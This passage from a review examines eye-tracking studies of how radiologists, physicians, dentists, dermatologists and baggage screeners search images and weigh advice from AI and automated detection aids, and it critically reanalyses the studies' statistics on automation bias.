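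The radiologists took an average of 3.8 seconds to reach the lesions with the AI and 3.4 seconds without it, again not a significant difference. Gommers and her co-authors suggest that radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the marked regions only after clicking the button. Coverage was 7.5% before the click and 4.7% after it, which fits this explanation, though the radiologists may also have spent less time on the images after the click.

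The researchers also sorted the missed cancers with Kundel's method, using the 1,000-millisecond threshold and a region that extended 3 degrees beyond the edge of each lesion. Gommers gives the results as percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers of misses:

| Kind of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition error | 50 | 24 |
| Decision error | 94 | 81 |
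| Total | 165 | 115 |

Search and recognition errors both fell by about half, but decision errors fell by only about a seventh, as one would expect if marks mainly help people notice things. However, the proportions of the three error types did not differ significantly between the sessions, so the pattern could be due to chance.

The wide region probably inflates the number of decision errors. At a viewing distance of 65 cm, 3 degrees is about 3.4 cm, so a radiologist could spend a second studying tissue 3 cm from the cancer and the method would count the cancer as examined and dismissed. The researchers chose the margin to allow for errors in the tracker and in the estimated size of the tumours. Their conclusions stayed the same with a larger region and with other time thresholds.

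### Did coverage show who benefited?

The thesis also reports each radiologist's results, so readers can compare changes in search coverage with changes in cancers found. Ten of the 12 radiologists covered less of the breast with the AI. One of them found 13 more of the 75 cancers while covering 1.9 percentage points less, and another found six fewer while covering 2.6 points less. The radiologist with the largest gain, 14 cancers, covered slightly more of the breast with the AI.

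Across all 12 radiologists, the correlation between the change in coverage and the change in sensitivity is about 0.09. With so few people, only a correlation stronger than about 0.58 would be statistically significant, so a moderate relation could easily have gone undetected. But an instructor with only the coverage figures could not have told which radiologists the AI had helped.

Radiologists also differ in how they search. Without the AI, coverage ranged from 7.0% to 18.1%, and the AI changed the average by only about 1.5 percentage points. A useful measure of reliance would therefore have to compare each radiologist's readings with and without the AI.

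The largest limitation is that the AI made few serious mistakes. It put no cancers in its low-risk category, and on its own it ranked the cases better than the radiologists did with its help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial in which the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe remarked that the readers could apparently have trusted this AI more. With such an accurate aid, a radiologist could search much less while losing almost no accuracy.

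One case suggests that an intermediate AI score can discourage radiologists from making a correct recall. A 50-year-old woman had a cancer visible as a poorly defined mass, and the AI rated her examination as intermediate risk. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her when reading without the AI, but only four did when reading with it. The sample included only four cancers rated intermediate risk, so it can't show how often this happens.

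### Ten British readers and an AI that was often wrong

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied the AI's mistakes directly. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. The AI displayed a prompt on any region it scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in another 14. It was right about the other 26 cancers and about six healthy women.

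When the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. A typical reader found ten of these 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the AI. This is a large effect for experienced readers who had previously read the same images without help.

False prompts seemed to do no harm. In those cases, median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women unaided and five or six with the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this to suggest that radiologists are reasonably sceptical of AI prompts.

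But the readers may have been relying on the AI here too, since they could take a prompt's low score as a sign that the region was probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI had placed two prompts scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured some of them.

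Gaze changed much less than accuracy did. When the AI missed the cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. When it gave a false prompt, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without AI. In Hall's article, Taib also links the shorter fixations to false prompts, although AuntMinnie links them to the missed cancers, probably by mistake.

### Did readers miss the cancers because they searched less?

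According to Taib, quoted by Hall, "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led readers to miss the cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* goes further, claiming that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism", but the evidence is too weak to support this.

A fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second is about 6%. Over the median 25 seconds that readers spent on a case without prompts, the difference is three-quarters of a fixation. Losing less than one fixation per case seems unlikely to almost halve the number of cancers found, unless the missing fixations would have landed on the cancer. A rate for the whole mammogram doesn't show where they would have landed.

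The rates are also strangely low. People usually make about three fixations per second, and half-second fixations at a rate of 0.47 per second would fill only about a quarter of the reading time. The count probably leaves out many fixations, such as those outside the breast or shorter than some minimum length. Losing slightly more tracking data in one round than in the other could alone produce a difference of 6%.

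Readers may also have made fewer fixations with the AI because they missed the cancer. A radiologist who spots a possible cancer will look at it again and compare it with the other view of the same breast. If this adds two or three fixations to a reading, then spotting these cancers 32 percentage points less often, as readers did with the AI, would lower the average by 0.6 to 1 fixation per reading, about as much as the researchers found. As with the air traffic controllers, comparing gaze only up to the moment of detection would avoid this problem.

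The cases in which the AI was right could help to settle this. An unmarked mammogram that contains a cancer looks much like an unmarked mammogram of a healthy breast until the radiologist notices the cancer. If people search less when there is no prompt, their fixation rate should fall in both. Taib's team found no change in gaze when the AI was right, which favours the idea that detecting a cancer causes the extra fixations. However, only six cases were healthy and correctly unmarked, too few to show a change of 6%.

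The gaze results could also be due to chance. They cover two measures in four kinds of case, or eight comparisons. If the AI had no effect on gaze and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one p-value as low as the 0.03 reported for fixation rate. The result for fixation length is statistically stronger, but that change was only 20 milliseconds and accompanied better decisions.

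Finally, every reader worked first without AI and then with it. By the second round they had already seen the images and may have become less willing to recall women for reasons unrelated to the AI. Recalling fewer women could explain both the drop in sensitivity and the rise in specificity. A general reluctance to recall should also have reduced sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, unless the marks offset this effect.

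A further experiment in Gommers's thesis largely answers this objection for accuracy. Nine radiologists read 150 cases in three sessions, one without AI, one with marks on request, and one with all the AI's output visible from the start. The order varied at random between radiologists. Judging from the averages, the AI gave low scores to nine of the 75 cancers, so the nine radiologists had 81 chances in each session to find one of these cancers. They found one 22 times without AI, 16 times with marks on request, and ten times with everything visible.

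The drops in sensitivity were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But across all 48 cases in which the AI's score was misleading, the radiologists' ratings distinguished women with cancer from healthy women significantly less well with either form of AI support. This better-designed experiment therefore gives some support to Taib's central finding about accuracy. A tracker recorded the radiologists' gaze throughout without requiring them to wear special equipment, and Gommers plans to use the recordings to study how the AI's errors affect search.

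The most useful analysis would apply Kundel's categories to the cancers the AI did not mark. An increase in search errors with the AI would mean that radiologists looked in fewer places, while an increase in decision errors instead would mean that they looked at the cancer but trusted the AI's low score over their own suspicion.

Such an analysis needs enough unmarked lesions. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of chest X-rays, the researchers set the accuracy of the AI's boxes themselves. They used 120 images with a nodule or mass and 60 without, and chose a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, so about 24 lesions had no box and about 12 healthy images had one. The study had only three radiologists, but a larger study could use the same design.

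### Efficient search or a risk of omission

Gommers and her co-authors describe the narrower search in their first experiment as more efficient. Experienced radiologists tend to look at less of an image than novices and still perform better, so covering more of the image is not necessarily better. With AI, radiologists also shifted time towards difficult cases, spending 20.1 seconds on cases it rated low risk, down from 25.1, and 47.2 seconds on those it rated medium-high, up from 36.7. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers says that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases.

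The same reassurance is dangerous when the low score is wrong. Research on lung images suggests that people seldom find what they don't look near. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, describes a study of CT scans in which radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung on average. In 990 of 992 correct detections, their gaze had come within 50 pixels of the nodule. Radiologists who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules, and the review of lung cancer detection also reports a strong association between coverage and correct detections. A radiologist who leaves part of the breast unsearched is therefore relying on the AI for that part.

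Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. A rough calculation can combine the two main studies. In Gommers's experiment, the AI raised sensitivity from 89.5% to 95.6% for cancers it rated very high risk, a gain of 6.1 points. In Taib's, it lowered sensitivity by 32 points for cancers it missed. Suppose radiologists read the mammograms of 1,000 women with cancer:

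| Cancers the AI misses | Extra cancers found | Cancers lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 16 | +42 |
| 100 | 55 | 32 | +23 |
| 200 | 49 | 64 | −15 |

The AI helps overall as long as it misses fewer than about 16% of the cancers. The exact figure is unreliable because the two studies used different AI systems and different readers. But the comparison shows that radiologists with AI can find more cancers in total while overlooking some they would have found alone.

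Results from real screening support the more optimistic view. Gommers describes a Swedish randomised trial in which AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. In a Danish programme, detection rose by 17% after AI was introduced. In both, the AI also decided which mammograms needed two readers, so the gains can't be attributed to prompts alone. These totals also don't show how many cancers radiologists missed because the AI had given a low score.

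Laboratory studies may overestimate or underestimate this risk. Two-thirds of the women in Taib's test set had cancer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* puts the typical share in screening below 1% and notes that people, including baggage screeners, miss rare targets more often. Radiologists at work will also see the AI proved right far more often than Taib's readers did, and may come to rely on it more. On the other hand, they may take more care at work because their decisions affect patients, unlike those in an experiment.

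### AI detection boxes in colonoscopy

A similar question arises in colonoscopy, where a doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel while looking for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can draw boxes around suspected ones on the live video. Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, reviewed 19 papers and found that certain gaze patterns are associated with higher rates of polyp detection. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* cites a meta-analysis of everyday practice in which AI did not improve the detection of adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancerous, and suggests that AI may not make up for differences in doctors' skill. To learn whether the boxes narrow the search, researchers would have to compare the same doctors' gaze with and without them, and include polyps that the AI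 fails to box. They would also need to examine the video itself, because a doctor can miss a polyp by never pointing the camera at it, and eye tracking alone can't detect that kind of miss.

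## Physicians shown explanations of AI advice

A mark on a mammogram shows where a suspicious spot is, but not why it is suspicious. Some medical AI systems also explain their advice, for example by listing the patient data that influenced it most. One argument for these explanations is that they help physicians recognise bad advice.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, break this argument into four steps. The physician receives an unsafe recommendation, reads the explanation that comes with it, finds that the explanation is flawed or doesn't justify such odd advice, and rejects the recommendation. For example, an AI might recommend a high dose of a drug that raises blood pressure and list low blood pressure as the main reason. A physician who sees normal blood pressure on the monitor then has grounds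 to reject the recommendation.

If physicians use explanations this way, they would plausibly, but not necessarily, look at an explanation more when the advice is bad. The physician in the example could spot the false reason in a second, but might need much longer to work through the explanation of a correct but surprising dose.

### Nineteen intensive-care physicians

Nagendran and colleagues tested the prediction in a hospital's simulation suite. The 19 participants had two months to 14 years of intensive care experience. Each wore eye-tracking glasses and assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin played the patient, with a vital signs monitor and a paper chart beside it. A researcher playing the nurse then asked for the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure), either of which can kill a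 patient if the dose is far too high or too low.

After the physician answered, a 60-inch screen next to the bed showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations. The physician could then change the prescription. The AI was fictitious, and its advice was safe for four of the patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

The physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. They averaged 94 fixations on each explanation when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but this difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself and conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect physicians from bad advice.

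Their averages suggest a less extreme split. Four explanations received a total of 376 fixations at 94 each, compared with 300 at 75 each. The explanations therefore received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or 29%. Fixations on the explanations rose by about 25%, and fixations on the rest of the screen rose by about 45%.

The study was also too small to show whether the explanations drew extra attention when the advice was unsafe. If the safe and unsafe scenarios are treated as separate samples, the published confidence intervals imply that, with unsafe advice, the true difference could be anywhere from 4 fewer to 42 more fixations per explanation. An increase of 42 would be 56%, more than the 37% increase for the screen as a whole. The researchers also calculated that they had too few participants to detect a difference in fixations on the explanations.

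The counts look too high. A scenario took 5.4 minutes on average, enough for about 970 fixations at the usual rate of three per second, and the physicians also had to examine the patient, the chart and the monitor. Fixations lasted only 135 milliseconds on the mannequin and about as long elsewhere, so the software may have split long fixations into short ones. Splitting would inflate both counts, so the comparison between safe and unsafe advice may still hold. But a physician who faced the screen for longer before answering would also make more fixations on it, whether or not they were checking anything.

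### Gaze and rated usefulness

To allow for the areas' different sizes, Nagendran and colleagues compared the share of gaze that each one received with the share it would have received by chance, given how much of the physician's view it filled. An explanation that filled 2% of the view and received 10% of the gaze would score 5. The four explanations scored as follows:

| Explanation | Gaze relative to chance |
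|---|---|
| The three past cases that most influenced the AI | 6.1 |
| Predicted change in short-term mortality after a dose change | 5.3 |
| How much better the AI rated this dose than the alternatives | 4.2 |
| The five most important items of patient data | 3.3 |

All four scored well above 1, so the physicians did not ignore them. For comparison, the vital signs monitor scored 12.5 and the paper chart 1.6.

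After the experiment, the physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations from 0 to 4. Explanations in general averaged 3.2, but the past cases averaged only 1.4, although they had attracted the most gaze for their size. The past cases were largely text, while the list of patient data was mostly graphical, so reading time may account for much of the difference in gaze. The physicians may have had to read the cases of three other patients before they could tell that the information was little help with the current patient.

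The number of fixations did not correlate with the rating for any of the four explanations. Nagendran and colleagues take this as evidence that relying only on self-reports misses important parts of how people use AI. It is equally a reason not to treat gaze as a measure of usefulness, because a physician may get everything they need from a good chart in two seconds.

The physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output, but 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, monitor and chart. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have concentrated less on the AI's output than the number of fixations suggests. The timing could also have contributed to the higher blink rate, since they saw the AI's advice only after the demanding part of the assessment was over.

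### Whether gaze showed who followed the advice

Because the physicians prescribed doses both before and after seeing the advice, the researchers could calculate how far it had moved them:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a physician first orders 200 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 600 and settles on 300, the influence score is 100/400, or 0.25. The score is 0 if the physician ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

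Fixation counts were not strongly related to this score for either safe or unsafe advice, so they did not show which physicians the AI had swayed. However, the 19 physicians received only two unsafe recommendations each, giving 38 chances to see someone follow or resist bad advice, so the study could have missed a moderate relation.

Physicians' final noradrenaline doses differed from the unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe advice by 0.04. But their final fluid doses were about as close to the unsafe advice (155 ml an hour away) as to the safe advice (171 ml an hour away). These differences don't show how much physicians changed their doses, because some may have started close to the recommended dose.

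A more serious problem is that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The four-step argument depends on the physician finding something wrong with the explanation of bad advice, but here physicians may have gained little by reading the explanation of a dangerous dose more closely. The experiment can show whether bad advice makes physicians turn to the explanations they have, but not whether an explanation that exposed the error would have helped.

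Nagendran and colleagues suggest an experiment with six conditions that would pair safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. They also cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. Participants may have taken any explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. If physicians do the same, explanations could increase automation bias.

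### What a saliency heatmap marks

A common form of explanation for medical images is the saliency heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the AI's output. *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* notes that researchers also use "saliency map" for pictures of where people looked. The heatmaps discussed here describe the software's calculation, not anyone's gaze.

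One of the most popular methods, Grad-CAM, uses the final layer of an image-recognition network that still keeps track of position. This layer contains many coarse grids, each of which records how strongly a certain visual pattern appears in each part of the image. The method gives every grid a weight, based on how much the score for the diagnosis would change if the values in that grid rose slightly. It then calculates the heat at each position x:

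heat(x) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(x))

Here Aₖ(x) is the strength of pattern k at that position, and wₖ is its weight. Suppose pattern 1 has a weight of 0.5 and pattern 2 a weight of −0.4, so pattern 2 counts against the diagnosis. At a position where their strengths are 3 and 2, the heat is 1.5 − 0.8, or 0.7. Where their strengths are 1 and 2, the sum is −0.3, and the method replaces it with zero. A physician therefore sees the same uncoloured area whether the network detected nothing relevant there or detected evidence against the diagnosis.

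The heatmap also doesn't show what the network responded to. Red at the base of a lung could mean that it detected fluid, or that it detected a tube inserted to drain the fluid. An AuntMinnieEurope article on training radiologists says the map indicates "where, not why". The diagnosis also may not depend on the red region. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that visual saliency differs from causal importance. One way to test for causal importance is to cover the region and see whether the network's answer changes.

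Saliency maps can be poor even at locating disease. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) cites a comparison of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM located disease best, but all seven did badly compared with human experts. Surgeons who tried several kinds of explanation in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated saliency maps the least effective overall. One complained that the map shows where the AI is looking but not whether it is confident.

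### Radiologists who saw heatmaps with wrong advice

One experiment suggests that heatmaps can reduce automation bias considerably. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with both AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category of suspicion.

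When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own, they followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. In another 180 cases, they gave their own rating first, then changed it from correct to the AI's wrong one 33.9% of the time without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

These are large reductions, but the heatmaps always came in the third session. By then the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and may have formed firmer opinions or learned that this AI made mistakes. Altering the ratings may also have made the errors unusually easy to detect. If the heatmaps came from the network's original calculation, an artificially raised rating could have appeared beside a heatmap with little colour in any suspicious area. When a network's own rating is wrong, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may match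 the rating.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they read 912 CT images again with heatmaps. The study provides little evidence about the effect of bad advice, because the heatmaps missed or barely highlighted the lesion in only about three to five images. Seeing the images a second time could also have raised the radiologists' accuracy.

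Neither result shows how the radiologists used the heatmaps. Those in Pesapane's study might have examined the coloured tissue more carefully, or merely become more suspicious of the AI when the colours looked odd. Gaze could help distinguish these possibilities, but a heatmap, like a mark on a mammogram, lies on top of the image. To compare time spent looking at each, researchers have to show the two side by side or record when the heatmap is switched on.

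### Dentists who could turn the AI off

*Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024) uses the second approach. Dentists looked for tooth decay on X-rays with software that could draw its findings on the image and list them beside it. The dentists could turn the drawing on and off, and they used it for about 24% of their viewing time. On average they first turned it on 44% of the way through that time, so they usually began by examining the plain X-ray.

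With AI available, the median time spent looking at the lists, tooth map and controls around the image rose from 2.3 to 5.5 seconds. Time spent on the X-ray itself did not differ significantly, at 54.4 seconds with AI and 49.1 without. The extra attention to the software therefore did not noticeably reduce attention to the X-ray.

The dentists' gaze moved from the list of findings to the X-ray 912 times in total and back 896 times, compared with 131 and 127 times when the AI was unavailable. Castner and colleagues worry that switching back and forth could interrupt experts who already search efficiently and slow them down. But a dentist who reads "decay, upper left molar" has to look at that molar to verify the finding. Deciding between these views would require knowing whether the dentists who switched more were better at rejecting false findings.

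### Explanations of skin cancer diagnoses

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used explanations that were more informative than a heatmap. The AI classified a magnified image of a skin lesion as melanoma or a harmless mole, named the visual features behind its diagnosis and outlined where they were. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions with only the AI's diagnosis to help them. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with the explanations as well. A webcam recorded the gaze of 51 of the dermatologists, and the other 25 wore an eye-tracking headset.

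The dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9% without explanations to 82.7% with them. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. The round with explanations always came second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

This improvement could have come from dermatologists rejecting more of the AI's wrong diagnoses or accepting more of its correct ones. In the 753 cases with gaze data, the dermatologists agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. If agreement rose by 1.9 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8, then they accepted correct diagnoses in an additional 2.3% of all cases and wrong ones in about 0.5% fewer, so most of the gain would come from accepting correct advice. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figures cover all 76 dermatologists and the agreement figures cover only some of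 them.

Chanda and colleagues counted all the fixations in each case without dividing them between the lesion and the explanation:

| | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 | 5.4 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 | 6.0 |

The dermatologists looked more when they disagreed with the AI, but the increase was almost as large without an explanation. The explanations added 2.5 fixations when they agreed and 3.1 when they disagreed, which is less than a second in either case at about 0.3 seconds per fixation. As with the intensive-care physicians, there is little sign that they turned to the explanations particularly when they doubted the advice. Chanda and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two phases in cases where the AI was wrong.

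Disagreement may not have caused the extra fixations. Difficult lesions could lead to both more fixations and more disagreement. Experience could also play a part. Among the dermatologists who wore the headset, the correlation between experience and fixations was −0.78 when the AI gave only a diagnosis, so less experienced dermatologists tended to make more fixations. If they also disagreed with the AI more often, that alone could explain why disagreement and extra fixations occurred together.

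### An explanation that sends readers back to the X-ray

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, designed an explanation to encourage people to check the AI's advice. Fifty-six medical students, resident physicians and attending physicians judged whether chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 X-rays and wrong for six. Half the participants could click a button to open a card that described where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the edge of the lung. The card contained no heatmap, confidence score or further diagnosis.

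The researchers defined separate areas of interest for the image, the advice and the card, so they could count cross-checks between the advice and the image. When the advice was wrong, participants without the card averaged 6.0 cross-checks and spent 4.3 seconds looking at the X-ray, while those with access to it averaged 8.5 cross-checks and 5.1 seconds. Access to the card was associated with a longer inspection overall, but not with a significant change in the share of time spent on the X-ray.

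In the statistical model, the card was associated with roughly 17% more cross-checks when the advice was correct and 36% more when it was wrong. This fits the idea that people used the card more productively when something was wrong. But every participant got wrong advice on the same six X-rays, and those images may have been ambiguous in ways that made the card more helpful.

Decisions changed much less than gaze. Participants correctly rejected the wrong advice 86 out of 168 times (51.2%) without the card and 95 out of 168 times (56.5%) with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues do not present this as an improvement in diagnosis, and they leave the question of whether cross-checks go with better decisions to future research. The group with the card also had more medical students (15, compared with 11), and less experienced readers may have needed to look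 at the X-ray more often.

### What a long look can mean

A physician may look at an explanation for a long time because they are using it, it confuses them, they have never seen one like it, or it has many words. Researchers cannot use total viewing time alone to distinguish these reasons, but some experimental designs allow them to do so.

Length is the easiest to control. One advantage of the identical explanations in Nagendran's study was that they kept the amount of text constant between safe and unsafe advice. Researchers could keep this control while varying the quality of explanations by writing good and poor versions with the same word count and layout. For the potassium screen described earlier, one version might be "Potassium was low yesterday and is high today" and the other "Potassium was low yesterday and magnesium was normal." A physician would need about the same time to read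 either, but only the first shows why the advice to give more potassium is wrong.

This comparison would also help researchers tell whether physicians are using the explanation or are confused by it. If they use it, they should reject the bad advice more often when they see the version that exposes the fault. If a version only confuses them, they may look at it longer without deciding any better. The order in which they look at things also provides some evidence. A doctor who reads that potassium is high today and immediately looks at the potassium row is probably checking the claim, while one who reads the same sentence three times without looking away from the panel may not have understood it. Researchers can also ask participants to think aloud or to answer a question about the explanation afterwards.

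Any effect of novelty on viewing time should fade with practice. Castner and colleagues saw a large difference in viewing time between X-rays with and without AI for the first few images, but the difference was less regular later. The three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' chest X-ray study always read with the AI's boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so the extra 4.9 seconds they took with the boxes may be partly due to the task being unfamiliar. Practice cases, a random order of conditions and a plot of viewing time against case number would help to reveal such an effect.

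But a new aid can also change how people search even after it is removed. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, recorded six trainee and six expert radiologists reading 50 chest X-rays before, during and after the use of an AI that marked findings and gave confidence scores. They divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid and measured how many changes it would take to turn one sequence of fixated squares into another. The trainees' sequences became less alike with the AI and remained so after it was removed, while the experts' did not change significantly. The sequences alone don't show whether the trainees were searching less well or had learned to adapt their search to the image.

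Han and colleagues let physicians choose whether to open the explanation. Choosing to open it is a clearer sign that a physician wanted it than a passing glance. However, the physicians who open it may be those who already doubt the advice, and they would then reject bad advice more often even if the explanation were useless. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign which physicians can open it and compare everyone in the two groups, including those who could have opened it but never did.

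## Airport baggage screeners with automated threat detection

Many airports give a screener 15 seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a cabin bag shows a gun, a knife or a bomb, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). The intensive-care physicians in Nagendran's experiment had several minutes for each patient. Real threats are extremely rare, so airports add artificial ones to test screeners and keep them alert, which raises the share of bags with a threat to about 2–4%. Objects in a bag also overlap, so a knife may lie behind a laptop.

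Detection software can give a direct cue, such as a box around the suspicious object, or an indirect cue, which is an alarm for the whole bag that doesn't show where the object is. CASRA, a security research centre in Zurich, says some systems detect explosives by their material, and newer ones detect guns and knives by their shape. Huegli and his co-authors report that up-to-date explosives detectors that X-ray a cabin bag from several angles catch 75% to 90% of bombs and give a false alarm for 6% to 20% of harmless bags.

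The software draws a box around a possible threat directly on the X-ray image, much as detection software marks a mammogram, so the main question is again how much of the rest of the image the screener searches.

### Finding a knife and recognising it

A screener can miss a knife because their eyes never reach it or because they look at it without recognising it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) reviews 15 years of eye-movement research on both problems.

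McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, measured how practice affects each of them, without an automated aid. Sixteen young adults, who were not professional screeners, searched 300 colour X-ray images in each of five sessions. One image in five contained a knife. Each participant searched for the same four knives in the first four sessions and for four unfamiliar ones in the last. The researchers counted a knife as fixated if gaze fell within 2 degrees of a rectangle drawn around it. Their averages imply these results for every 100 knives:

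| | First session | Fourth session | Unfamiliar knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixated and found | 53 | 59 | 59 |
| Fixated and missed | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| Not fixated but found | 17 | 21 | 17 |
| Not fixated and missed | 14 | 13 | 14 |

Practice more than halved the number of knives that participants looked at but missed. It did not significantly change how many knives they looked at, although they needed fewer eye movements to reach them. Part of the improvement disappeared when the knives were unfamiliar, so some of what participants had learned was what particular knives look like.

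They also found more than half of the knives they never fixated. They reported a knife in only about 5% of the bags without one, so guessing can't explain this, and they must have recognised many knives with peripheral vision. In the lung scans described earlier, gaze had come close to the nodule in almost every correct detection, but a knife is much bigger than a nodule and has a more distinctive shape. A missing fixation is therefore weaker evidence of a missed object in a bag than in a lung scan.

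After practice, most of the remaining misses were knives that participants had not fixated. A box could help with these by drawing participants' eyes to them. If participants had fixated every knife and recognised 89% of them, as they did with the knives they fixated in the fourth session, they would have found 89 out of 100 instead of 80. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the knives they didn't fixate may have been harder to recognise, and some fixations may have happened because a participant had already noticed the knife and wanted to confirm it.

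### A circle around the object or a border around the bag

*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared direct and indirect cues and recorded eye movements. The direct cue was a green circle around a possible threat, and the indirect cue was a green border around the whole image. Participants screened bags with one of these cues and then without it, while a control group worked without cues both times.

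People with the circle spent more time inspecting the threat than those with the border, and they relied on their aid more appropriately. After the aid was removed, people who had used one did better than the control group, and those who had used the more reliable version of the circle gained the most. Goh suggests that the longer inspection helped them recognise threats later. This fits McCarley's finding that practice mainly improves recognition, since users who see a knife circled also learn what a knife looks like in an X-ray.

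Time spent on the threat doesn't show how much of the rest of the bag people searched. Goh warns that direct cues can cause attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on the marked spot and neglect everything else. In a related experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, which Huegli and colleagues summarise, students looked for knives in greyscale images. Direct cues helped them, especially when the aid was reliable, but they missed most of the knives when the cue marked the wrong place. These results suggest that tunnelling can be serious, but they come from the students' decisions, so they don't show whether the students looked at the knives.

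Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured without an eye tracker how much of each bag people searched with and without an indirect cue from an automated aid. The 45 novices saw the whole image for a fifth of a second before it turned grey. They then used the mouse to move a small window that uncovered one part at a time. In half the experiment, the aid put a red border around the image if it classified the bag as containing a threat and a green border otherwise. The aid was right for 85% of the bags.

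The novices searched less of the threat-free bags when they had the aid. The gap in area uncovered between bags with and without a threat shrank from 22 to 18 percentage points. In each block of 60 bags, the aid correctly cleared 22 of the 30 threat-free ones and gave false alarms for the other eight. If people searched more carefully after a false alarm, the average for threat-free bags would understate how much a green border, the aid's signal that a bag was clear, shortened their search.

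This shorter search had little effect on overall detection. The published averages imply that participants correctly judged roughly 90% of the bags containing a threat, with or without the aid, while their accuracy on harmless bags fell from about 87% without it to 83% with it. But the aid wrongly cleared only two dangerous bags per participant, too few to show how often people miss a threat that the aid has missed.

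The mouse window also differs from normal vision. McCarley's participants often noticed a knife out of the corner of their eye, which people using the mouse window couldn't do after the brief preview. Moving a mouse takes more effort than moving the eyes, so people may stop searching sooner.

Neither experiment shows which kind of cue leaves more of the bag unsearched. To find out, researchers would have to test both cues, at the same reliability, on comparable screeners and measure gaze coverage. The answer may depend on whether the aid raises an alarm. If it does, a box could lead screeners to search less of the bag. If there is no alarm, a green border could lead them to stop searching. The absence of a box could have the same effect, even if the software checks only for explosives, not knives.

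### A knife outside the box

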